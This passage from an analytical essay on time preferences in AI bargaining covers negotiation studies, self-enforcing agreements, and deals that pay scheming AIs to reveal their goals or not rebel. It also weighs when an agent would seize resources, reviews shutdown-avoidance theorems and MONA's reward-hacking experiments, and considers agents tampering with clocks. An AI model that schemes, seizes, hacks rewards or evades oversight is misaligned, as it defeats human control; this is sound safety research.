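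This tendency can protect an impatient person. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining program that starts from the formula for unequal patience and multiplies both discount factors by 0.97 when the length of the game is unknown. If the human's factor is 0.90 and the program's is 0.99, this adjustment raises the human's share from 8% to about 21% when the program proposes. But the program offers people at least 37%, compared with a minimum of 26% for other AI agents. The minimum for people is set at that level because they will reject a lopsided offer even when that leaves them worse off.

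A town known to walk away from unfair deals might therefore get much more than 2%. It would have to keep walking away when the stakes were very large, which would be harder for a council whose residents needed the energy.

Some evidence suggests that patience helps outside the laboratory. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices. Experienced traders also did better, so patient buyers may owe part of their advantage to skill.

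When delay carries no explicit penalty, people often settle near the middle. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with language models in negotiations where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 would suit both sides. People settled at about $230,000. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, consistently settled at $225,000 when they could exchange only numbers, which gave the buyer the entire gain. Differences in patience don't explain this result, so models can reach very unequal deals for other reasons.

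Direct evidence on how people bargain with AI when the two sides discount the future differently is limited. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses 1,788 decisions by people who played an alternating-offers game against language models. Each player had a separate discount factor, presented as inflation, and both got nothing if they ran out of rounds. The study tests how well other models predict these decisions. A similar game could show whether people who face high inflation accept smaller shares from an AI than from another person.

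### How language models bargain

Liang and Xu ran the most detailed test of how stated patience affects bargains between language models. A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total price of a product that cost $30 to make and sold for $60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. The models took turns making offers, could add written messages, and got nothing if they failed to agree within ten rounds. The prompt gave both sides' discount factors. The full study covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

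The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took almost three rounds on average, rather than the predicted 1.25. The next table shows how much of the gain the buyer received when one side was much more patient than the other.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Predicted buyer share | Same model on both sides | Leading models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
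| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

Patience helped in both kinds of pairing, but much less than theory predicts, because the models stayed closer to an equal split, possibly because they learn ideas about fairness from human writing. GPT-5.2 reasoned in terms of fair splits, while Gemini 3 Pro discussed the difference in patience directly and opened by claiming 82–92% of the gain.

Liang and Xu's results imply that patience accounts for about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share. They report a figure of 90%, but that is a percentage of the variation explained by the four factors in their analysis, which is only about 15% of the total. The buyer's share also varied with the company that made the model, which wasn't one of the four factors. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with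 OpenAI's models.

Capability also mattered, unlike in the alternating-offers game. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the gain when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got only 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2. This difference of 17 percentage points is less than half the difference patience made in the same pairings, where the buyer's share ranged from 26% to 67%. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly by holding out longer, so in practice a more capable model may benefit from being more willing to wait.

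Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with discounting removed from both the prompt and the payoffs, and compared them with 540 in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Without discounting, the average length rose from 3.4 rounds to 4.0, while the total gain from the deals hardly changed. The buyer's share rose from 32% to 40% for OpenAI's models, fell from 51% to 49% for Google's, and rose from 70% to 73% for Alibaba's. The companies stayed in the same order, so that order doesn't depend on telling the models to discount.

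In theory, any division can be an equilibrium when neither side loses anything by waiting. The models still settled on divisions typical of models from the same developer, which suggests that habits from training shape the outcome when discounting doesn't determine it. The comparison doesn't show how patient the models themselves are, because both sides had equal discount factors in one condition and none in the other. To test that, an experimenter could give the models no discount factors but let them use whatever they won for a continuing task, so that a slow negotiation would leave them less time to use it.

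## Who pays and who performs first

A long-term agreement creates the most value if the impatient side gets its benefits early and the patient side gets them late. But a side that has already received its benefits has less reason to keep its part of the agreement, so the most valuable order may not be one that both sides will stick to.

### Trading early benefits for late ones

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players with different discount factors can both gain in a repeated game if the less patient player receives more of the payoff early and the more patient player receives more later. Fujishige and Chen (2013) showed that a longer game generally lets the players achieve more, because they can trade more flexibly over time.

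Lehrer and Pauzner also found that, however patient players are, they can't sustain many of these trades, even ones that would give each player more in total than it could secure alone.

The desert agreement shows how this can happen. Suppose the town discounts at 5% a year and the agent at 0.1%, and either could secure 0.2 units of energy a year by refusing to cooperate. If the town gets the first 99 years and the agent gets everything afterwards, the agreement is worth 20.8 units to the town when it signs, and refusing is worth only 4.2. But in year 99, the town gets nothing by handing over the desert and 4.2 units by refusing. A more patient town would have even more reason to refuse, because at a discount rate of 0.5%, refusing would be worth about 40 units.

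The agent could solve this by letting the town keep at least 0.2 units a year after the handover. That would reduce the value of the agent's share from about 907 units to 725, which is still much more than the value of half of each year's energy (about 500).

People seem to find trades over time easily. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* reports an experiment in which players with very different discount factors often let the impatient one have the higher payoff for an initial phase. Even a small difference in patience significantly reduced failures to coordinate, because players could use it to decide who should get the higher payoff first. But players in a coordination game want to match each other's choices, so nobody faced the town's temptation to take the early benefits and then refuse to hand over what it owed.

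### Why agreements hold rewards back

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considers an employer and a worker with the same discount factor. The employer has to honour the terms for the current period, but the worker can take the wage and shirk. He proves that every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually settles into the version that is best for the worker, the party who can cheat. The employer takes its share of the gains early because a high wage later gives the worker a reason to work in every earlier period, which a high wage at the start would not do.

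For example, suppose h hours of work produce h units and take effort that is as bad for the worker as losing h²/20 units, and each period counts 0.4 times as much as the one before. The employer dismisses any worker who shirks, and a dismissed worker gets nothing. Under the best agreement for the employer, the worker does eight hours unpaid in the first period, then eight hours in each later period for a wage of 8, which is everything they produce. The first period's effort is as bad as losing 3.2 units, and the later wages, minus the effort of earning them, are worth exactly 3.2 units at the start. A worker who shirked would save the effort but lose the wages, so they have no reason to shirk.

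The employer now also has a reason to cheat. It makes no profit after the first period, so it would gain by dismissing the worker and hiring someone else to do eight unpaid hours. Ray rules out breaking the current period's terms but acknowledges that the employer's credibility over the whole agreement is an issue.

Rewards can sometimes come early. A worker with all the bargaining power would get the high wage from the start, and if the worker were patient enough, the threat of dismissal would be sufficient without an unpaid phase.

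Foreign investment raises the same problem on a larger scale. When a company builds a mine abroad, the host country may gain in the short term by seizing it. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1994) start from the fact that international contracts are practically impossible to enforce, so the country will leave the mine alone only if future trade is worth more to it than seizing the mine. According to Ray, Thomas and Worrall show that the future gains shift over time towards the side with the power to seize. In Ray's lending example, based partly on their model, loans also start small and grow. Similarly, a town that didn't trust an AI could supply it with a few solar panels at first, then increase both the number of panels and the AI's share of the energy.

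Delaying rewards costs nothing in itself when both sides discount at the same rate, as in Ray's model, but it is expensive when the side that might cheat is much less patient. An AI that discounts at 20% a year would want 619 units in ten years instead of 100 now. To a payer that discounts at 1%, that promise is equivalent to paying about 561 today. If the side that might cheat is the more patient one, delaying its reward creates value and gives it a reason to perform.

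### What the agent risks by not waiting

The desert agreement delays the patient side's reward, so it should restrain a patient agent well. Suppose the agent could try to seize the desert on the day of signing. If it succeeds, it gets the whole desert, which it values at 1,001 units. If it fails, it loses its right to the desert in the later years, which it values at 907. It therefore gains by trying only if the chance of failure is below 9.4%. By year 50 the handover is closer, so the limit falls to 4.8%.

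An agent that discounts at 5% would try to seize the desert unless the chance of failure was above 99.2%. It values the right to the later years at only 0.17 units, so it has almost nothing to lose. A promise of land in a century can therefore restrain a very patient agent but would hardly restrain one as impatient as the town.

These figures assume that the agent expects the town to keep its promise. If the patient agent thinks the handover has only a 50% chance of happening, it will attempt a seizure whenever the chance of failure is below about 55%. An unreliable town therefore risks a seizure long before year 99. An agent that expects to be much stronger by then may worry less about the town breaking its promise, because it could take the desert anyway.

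After the handover, the agent has its reward. If it has also promised to leave the neighbouring land alone, it will need another reason to keep that promise, such as continued trade or a further payment.

### Paying now or in ten years

Suppose people owe an AI 100 units of money for a task. They can pay at once, or invest the money at 5% a year and pay 163 in ten years. The table shows how the AI's discount rate affects which option it chooses if it cares only about the average outcome.

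| AI's discount rate | Value today of 163 in ten years | Lowest chance of payment at which it would wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | None |
| 5% | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 147 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 62% |

An AI with a 20% annual discount rate prefers to be paid now even if later payment is certain. With a 1% rate, it will wait if it thinks the chance of payment is above 68%. A 68% chance is equivalent to a risk of about 3.8% a year that the promise fails.

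Even a patient AI that trusts people to pay has no reason to wait if it can take the 100 now and invest it at 5% itself. Waiting helps such an AI only if it can't safely own or invest money, which is roughly the situation of AI systems under current law. Giving AIs property rights might therefore make them less willing to accept delayed payment.

### When people withhold what they produce

In one of Thompson's games, a very strong AI has to pay first. It can deal with people only once, so it wouldn't lose future income by robbing them. Thompson adapts the game from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

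People first decide how much zinc to mine. If they mine a lot, the AI takes it all, so they mine only enough for their own needs. The AI then has three options. It can take the little they have, which gives it s. It can ignore them and get I by using its effort elsewhere. Or it can pay in advance for zinc that people will mine and deliver one period later. The zinc is worth E to the AI after the cost of paying for it, but the AI has to wait, so the purchase is worth βE today, where β is its discount factor for that period. Thompson assumes that E > I > s, so the AI pays in advance if βE is at least I, or

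β ≥ I/E.

If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI needs a β of at least 0.8. If delivery takes a year, that means a discount rate of at most 25% a year. If delivery takes a month, an AI that discounts at 1,300% a year would still pay.

In the model, people deliver because the AI will otherwise take what they have. But Thompson assumes that they benefit equally from the advance whether or not they mine, which leaves out the effort of mining. If that effort is worse for people than losing what the AI could seize, they would do better to keep the advance and not work, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't give them the advance. The AI must also be unable to take the advance back. Food that people have eaten or a vaccine they have received would meet this condition better than gold.

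The game assumes that people can withhold what the AI wants. They can refuse to mine zinc, but they can't withhold sunlight or land, which the AI can take without their work. Their refusal also matters less if the AI has good alternatives. If I rises from 40 to 49, for example because the AI has built its own mining robots, the AI needs a β of at least 0.98 to pay. If I exceeds E, the AI won't pay, however patient it is.

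A strong AI might also force people to work by threatening to hurt them, an option the game leaves out. If the AI ignores people, they may be stuck at subsistence, because the AI would take anything extra they produced.

### Holding payment until people can judge the work

People are still much stronger than today's AI systems, so current proposals are mostly about how people could pay AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers *schemers*, AIs that hide their real goals and behave well only while it suits them. An early schemer would have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and would expect more capable models to replace it. Developers could pay it to reveal its goals, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research.

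The money would go to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf, as long as the spending did no harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects most of it to stay invested in escrow until the upheaval caused by advanced AI is over. Investigators with better tools could then check stored records to see whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would be paid only if people stayed in control, which would give it a reason to want that in the meantime, similar to the reason Ray's worker has to keep working.

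Redwood Research acknowledges that this won't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now. Replacing the AI could cause the same problem, because an AI that cares only about what it can do itself gets nothing from a fund that pays out after it is deleted. The developer could reduce this risk by storing the AI's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and running it again later. Redwood Research already recommends storing them for the investigation.

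Instead of holding an AI's payment in escrow, people can pay it early. This suits an AI that discounts the future steeply or doubts that the escrow will survive, and each payment adds to a record that later AIs can check. But people may pay for work that turns out to be worthless or harmful. They can limit their losses by paying only part at first and restricting how the AI spends it.

They can also choose tasks they can check quickly. If an AI points out a flaw it hid in a program, engineers can confirm the flaw and pay the same day. Neither side has to be patient or trust the other for long. Safety research is much harder to judge, and a promise not to seize power is harder still, because an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity behaves just like one that is keeping its promise. The desert agreement depends on this kind of restraint, so quick deals couldn't replace it, though they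 could prepare for it.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends different payments for different kinds of work: an early lump sum for a single act, a wage for continuing work, and a later lump sum for work that is hard to judge. People could shorten the wait for this later payment by auditing parts of the work in depth or having a second AI criticise the work.

An AI might also be unable to perform, because a deal that a model accepts in one conversation may have no effect on what it does in another. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that it knows about the deal in every conversation. For a hundred-year agreement, someone would have to repeat this training for every successor model that was supposed to keep the promise.

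### Whether an AI could trust a human promise

An AI can't sue a developer that fails to pay, because it isn't a legal person. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests a way around this that needs no change in the law:

1. The AI names several people it trusts.
2. The developer signs a contract with each of them. The person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay the person if the AI keeps to the terms and would spend the money acceptably.
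3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks.

Courts can enforce the contract in the second step, because both parties are legal persons, but nobody can enforce the promise in the third. One reader of the proposal suggested giving the money to an escrow agent, so that the trusted people would only judge whether the AI had earned it and wouldn't be tempted to keep it. Nardo later wrote that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from any legal or cryptographic mechanism.

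That is a weakness over a century, because everyone the AI named will be dead before the handover. An institution could last long enough, but the AI would have to trust trustees who haven't been born yet. A company also has the authority to promise only what it owns, such as its money, and not a desert that belongs to a town or a state.

The AI also has to believe that the contract exists. Developers control most of what a model sees and could show it a forged one. Nardo argues that forgery would be harder if the AI could use the internet freely, since a video call with a trusted person is harder to fake than an email, though another reader pointed out that this would also make the AI harder to monitor. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests setting aside channels on which developers never make false offers. But developers often test models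 in invented situations, and a model that has learned this has good reason to doubt a real offer.

Not everyone wants such promises to be credible. One critic of Nardo's proposal objected that prominent researchers shouldn't feel obliged to an AI, because that would give the AI another way to manipulate society. The objection seems stronger for large promises than for small ones, since someone who owes an AI a few hundred dollars is unlikely to betray anyone because of the debt.

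### Impatience and risk aversion

An AI may reject a delayed payment because it dislikes risk. *Risk aversion* means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff, such as $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. Both options can be settled today, so this preference doesn't depend on patience. An impatient AI might choose $100 today over a guaranteed $150 next year.

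In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that people could afford to pay them not to rebel. In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI's wealth includes the present value of its future payments. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of paying if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because its utility can't exceed 1 however wealthy it becomes. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average outcome, would need an offer of about 98% of what it could gain by rebelling.

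The more heavily an AI discounts the future, the more people have to offer it to accept a delayed payment. Forethought calculates that if the AI discounts at 10% a year, they would have to offer about $633 to be paid in five years, or about $4.9 million to be paid in 99 years. At a discount rate of 1%, the 99-year payment would only have to be about $1,050. Even a very risk-averse AI can therefore be expensive to pay in the distant future.

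With a wage, neither side has to trust the other with much at any one time. At a 10% discount rate, $394 is worth about as much as 10 cents a day forever. A more patient AI, with a 1% discount rate, would accept about 1 cent a day because it would give more weight to the wages it could lose.

Risk aversion also affects the earlier choice between 100 now and 163 in ten years. The next table compares two AIs that both discount at 1% a year. One is risk-neutral, and the other has the utility function above. The sums are in dollars.

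| Alternative to $100 now | Chance of later payment the risk-neutral AI needs | Chance the risk-averse AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| $163 in ten years | 68% | 82% |
| $50 now and $81 in ten years | 68% | 75% |

Splitting the payment makes the risk-averse AI more willing to wait, because it keeps part of the payment if the promise fails. Splitting it makes no difference to the risk-neutral AI. An experimenter could therefore offer to pay half at once to help find out why an AI refuses to wait.

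The plan fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of payment. Forethought accepts that this might be true of extremely powerful AIs, so it recommends making deals with weaker ones first.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be stronger

If an AI's bargaining position improves as it becomes more capable, people may do better to settle the terms early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as an owner can insure a house only before it burns down.

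Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and ending up with 10,000 units of resources, while the loser gets 1. If each side values resources logarithmically, so that every doubling adds the same benefit, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would much prefer an equal split of 5,000 each.

The same arithmetic would apply to people and an AI with these preferences. If the AI's chance of winning rose above about 92%, it would no longer accept an equal split. At 99%, people would have to give it at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units. But an AI that values every unit equally would gain practically nothing from an equal split even at the start, since a 50% chance of 10,000 is worth 5,000 to it. The case for an early deal therefore depends on the AI being risk-averse, no matter how patient it is.

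An early deal also has to hold after one side becomes stronger. Forethought suggests that the parties could grow at the same pace, with each watching the other and responding to small violations. This requires both sides to be patient, and it fails if either can secretly build something that gives it a decisive advantage. The parties could instead agree for a limited period and renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after thirty years. But whoever is stronger at the review can demand better terms, so both sides have a reason to compete for strength beforehand.

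Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people may agree to them before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, so a few insiders became extremely rich. Someone who sold a claim to future resources for money to spend now might likewise regret their impatience.

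As safeguards, Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%, and letting an agreed adjudicator cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. A cancellation clause would weaken the agent's reason to wait in the desert agreement, because most of the agreement's value to the agent lies in the distant future. If the clause had a 10% chance of cancelling the handover, the patient agent would risk an immediate seizure whenever the chance of failure was below about 18%, compared with 9.4% without the clause.

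## Designing an AI to care only about the near future

A developer might try to choose how patient an agent is rather than take it as given. Some people have proposed making AI systems impatient, so that they would have no reason to work for years to gain power.

### A steep rate or a cut-off date

One version of the proposal gives the agent a steep discount rate. Suppose an agent following a plan loses 10 units of value now, because it has to hide resources and neglect its work, and gains 400 units in ten years, when it takes control of something valuable. An agent that discounts at 5% a year values the 400 units at 246 and goes ahead. At 50% a year, it values them at 6.9 and rejects the plan. It would still go ahead for 600 units, so a steep rate makes long plans less attractive without ruling them out.

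In the other version, the AI cares about nothing that happens after a set date. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies this to an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. To profit from deceiving people, the oracle has to think of a plan, start it, and wait until it has made the oracle powerful. If the cut-off comes before the payoff, the plan is worthless to the oracle, no matter how large the payoff is. The oracle might even describe the plan to people if it got credit for a useful answer.

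But the agent gives full weight to everything before the cut-off. If the same plan took four years and the cut-off was five years away, the agent would value the prize at 400. An agent that discounts at 50% a year would value it at 79, and both would go ahead with the plan.

An agent with a cut-off also needs to know the time. The post suggests hardware that measures time by a physical process the agent can't alter, such as radioactive decay. This protection matters more if the agent's goal refers to the clock's reading rather than the real date, because the agent can then gain by stopping the clock, so that everything it earns afterwards still counts. An agent whose goal refers to the real date would only mislead itself by tampering with its clock.

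### Control through incentives

In the 2010 forum debate about discounting human welfare, the participant who wanted an AI to discount welfare as people do also wanted developers to hard-wire a steep discount rate. The participant thought very patient agents would be extremely difficult to control through market incentives. The example above shows why. A payment of 7 units today is enough to persuade the agent with the 50% discount rate to give up a prize of 400 in ten years, even if pursuing the prize costs nothing. It would take 246 to persuade the agent with the 5% rate.

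Another participant replied that the machine would soon have all the wealth, and people would have nothing left to bargain with. The first participant answered that an impatient machine would spend its wealth instead of investing it. That seems right for wealth the machine already has. An investor with logarithmic utility who discounts at 50% a year and earns a 5% return keeps 70% of its wealth each year, and has about 3% left after ten years. But the machine could stay rich if it earned a lot every year, or if it could take things without paying.

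The critic preferred to program the machine to want what people want, which would make incentives unnecessary. The first participant thought people would still need something to offer it, because their wishes would change. People could build a machine that valued their approval but steeply discounted future approval, so that it wouldn't displease them now to win more approval much later.

Pitis describes how an agent with two aims changes its mind unless the weights of the aims shift over time. A machine with two discount rates has this problem. Suppose it discounts approval at 50% a year and human welfare at 5%. If it shifts the weights to stay consistent, after ten years approval will have about 3% of its original weight relative to welfare, and people would have very little to offer the machine.

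### Discounting in the power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) provides the most formal evidence on whether impatience would help. Turner, Smith and colleagues study agents that move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and maximise the discounted total. They measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

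In the main example, the agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. A reward function's rewards can be reassigned to different states in various ways. If one choice offers a copy of all the options that another offers, and perhaps more, at least as many of all the possible reassignments favour the first choice as the second. This result holds for every discount factor, but only in environments with strict symmetries.

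At a discount factor of zero, the agent looks only at the reward in the next state, so further options make no difference. A simplified version of the example shows what happens in between. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent can shut down and collect that state's reward forever, or spend one step in a hallway and then settle in the best of n rooms. The chance that it avoids shutdown is

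(1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

| Discount factor per step (γ) | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 2 rooms | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 99% |

So impatience weakens the agent's tendency to avoid shutdown in this case, but removes it completely only when the agent ignores everything after the next step.

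Turner and colleagues' broader result on shutdown covers only agents that maximise average reward over the long run, the limit as γ approaches 1. For most reward functions, such an agent playing Pac-Man would avoid dying, because a dead player can't reach any other state. They conjecture that agents with a γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They don't prove that a steep discount rate makes an agent safe, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier agents might just gather power that is useful in the short term.

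The theorems' implications for trained systems are also unclear. They concern agents that choose perfectly in environments they can fully observe, and as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so counting reassignments of those rewards is little help in predicting what it will do. He imagines adding a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most reassignments would then favour counting sheep forever. If the theorem is a poor reason to expect this of real agents, a better argument is also needed for predicting that they will avoid shutdown.

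Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that existing theorems about power-seeking rest on specific assumptions about goals, typically that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He instead considers agents that can rank final outcomes in any way. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks this claim often won't help us predict what an agent does unless we know its goal. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney's agents needn't have a discount factor that a developer could lower, so the developer would have to make the ranking itself favour early results.

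### Training for short horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a way to train for short horizons. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step for the rewards that follow it. MONA credits each step only for its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor (γ) of zero. An agent trained only this way might never learn to prepare for anything, so an overseer adds a reward for steps that look useful for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge each step without seeing how it turns out.

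The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two:

- **Writing code.** The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests.
- **Judging loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.
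- **Pushing boxes.** A simple agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the game. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

In the box game, agents trained over longer horizons cheated more often. In the loan setting, cheating also returned when approval was based on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy's decision. The method therefore depends on an overseer who can recognise a good step without waiting for its results.

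In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined how hard it is to build an overseer for MONA. In the data released for the box game, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath replaced this overseer with simple models that had learned to recognise good and bad actions. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His training runs were also much shorter, with at most 3,072 steps against about a million in the original.

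MONA is designed to make an agent's long-term plans come from its overseer's judgement instead of from trial and error. This could prevent some dangerous plans, but it doesn't necessarily produce an agent that ignores the future, and it is different from giving an agent a steep discount rate and confirming that it has one.

### Long tasks, quick harm and the past

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an overseer's approval can guide even an agent that cares only about the next week through a long project, such as building a railway, one step at a time. But the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. In January 2025 they advised developers not to use their method, MONA, on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited.

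Developers may also have commercial reasons to avoid short horizons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that a short-sighted AI could avoid seeking resources and protecting itself "at least to some degree", but expects the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that developers already rely too much on users' immediate reactions and neglect their long-term welfare. Giving an agent a short horizon is compatible with protecting users' long-term welfare, because an overseer can judge today's action by its likely effects in ten years while the agent cares only about today's judgement.

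A short horizon also doesn't prevent harm that quickly benefits the agent. An agent told to make money might send ransomware and collect the ransom within days. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage. This gets harder as agents become faster. If a plan needs ten years of thought at human speed, an agent that thinks 100 times faster needs about five weeks. Some harm also comes from neglect, because an agent that discounts at 50% a year gives damage thirty years away 0.0005% of its full weight.

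Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step cheating, so a model that already has a "character" of its own may still cheat.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a stranger objection in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*. Suppose an agent discounts at 10% a year from the day it starts, and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. After about 70 years, it gives the present only about 0.1% of the weight it gives its first day. The agent might then do best to look for a way to travel back to that day, even though its preferences never changed.

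Commenters thought 0.1% was far too high, and that an hour spent on the search might hardly improve the chance of success. Armstrong replied that steady discounting eventually makes up for almost any small probability. If the chance were 100 orders of magnitude smaller, this would take about 2,400 more years, or about six minutes for designs that discount at 90% per second. If the AI had a cut-off date instead, only the past would count after that date, so any chance of changing it would outweigh everything else.

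Armstrong's remedy is to keep reducing the value the agent gives to the past, which doesn't affect its choices about the future. He admits that the agent could still build a helper that discovers time travel and returns with resources for the agent to use now. He thinks designers should use discounting only as a practical tool for designs that need it.

### Whether the agent would stay impatient

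The common objection that a capable agent would notice and remove an artificial limit on its planning applies when the limit is separate from the agent's goal. If the agent wants results next century and a filter blocks its long plans, it has a reason to disable the filter. An agent with a steep exponential discount rate or a fixed cut-off date gives results next century little or no value, so it has no reason to become more patient.

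Other kinds of short-sighted agent would want to change how they discount the future. A hyperbolic discounter could lock in the weight it now gives each future date, and would then become more patient as time passed. An agent that always cares only about the next twelve months would want its later self to keep caring about the current twelve. If it made that change, it would never care about anything after the first year.

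The agent also has little reason to build helpers that care only about the near future. Suppose it cares only about this week and can finish its work faster by launching a program that plans for decades. The agent doesn't care what the program does next month, so it won't spend any time making sure that the program stops. Developers would have to restrict what the agent can build as well as what it wants.

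### The agreements that remain possible

Impatience discourages an AI from making long plans, but it also weakens its incentive to keep long-term agreements. The promise of receiving the desert in 99 years would hardly restrain an agent that discounts at 5% a year, let alone one that discounts at 50%. The agent at 50% has a yearly discount factor of 0.67. In the numerical example of Thompson's model, it would need 0.78 to hold back if people took a year to respond to a breach, so it would seize everything. It would hold back only if they could respond within about seven months.

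More frequent payments give the agent more reason to keep an agreement, up to a point. Suppose an agreement pays the agent an average of one unit a year, starting at the end of the first payment period. The table shows how much all the future payments are worth to the agent, in units. The agent prefers to keep the agreement as long as it would gain less than this by breaking it.

| Time between payments | Agent at 0.1% a year | Agent at 5% a year | Agent at 50% a year |
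|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 1,000 | 20.5 | 2.4 |
| A year | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Ten years | 996 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
| A hundred years | 951 | 0.8 | Practically 0 |

The timing of payments hardly matters to the very patient agent, but paying every month instead of every ten years makes the agreement about 14 times as valuable to the agent with a 50% discount rate. Even with continuous payment, though, the agreement would be worth less than 2.5 units to that agent, so it would break the agreement for any larger gain. People would have to make sure it never had the chance to gain that much.

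An impatient agent would lose little by letting the town have the desert in the distant future. If the agent had the desert for the first three years and the town had it from then on, the agent would get 70% of what the whole desert is worth to it. A town that discounts at 5% would get 86% of the value it places on the desert. But at the end of the third year, the agent would have a reason to stay, because staying forever would be worth 3 units to it and leaving would bring it nothing. Getting back a deposit of 3 units would persuade it to leave, but the agent would lose as much by waiting three years for the deposit as it would gain from the three years of energy.

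A monthly lease works better if the town can evict the agent. If eviction takes a year, a deposit of 1 unit is enough, because the agent can't gain more than that by overstaying. The agent loses about 0.03 units by waiting a month to get the deposit back, but it gets energy worth about 0.08 units, so it still gains from the lease. The town can renew the lease every month for a century without relying on a promise that lasts longer than a month.

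Short leases also suit an agent with a cut-off date, provided that the last lease ends and the town returns the deposit before that date, because the agent won't care about losing the deposit afterwards. If the agent becomes too strong to evict, the deposit has to be worth more to it than permanent possession. A month's delay in returning a deposit that large is about as bad for the agent as losing a month's energy.
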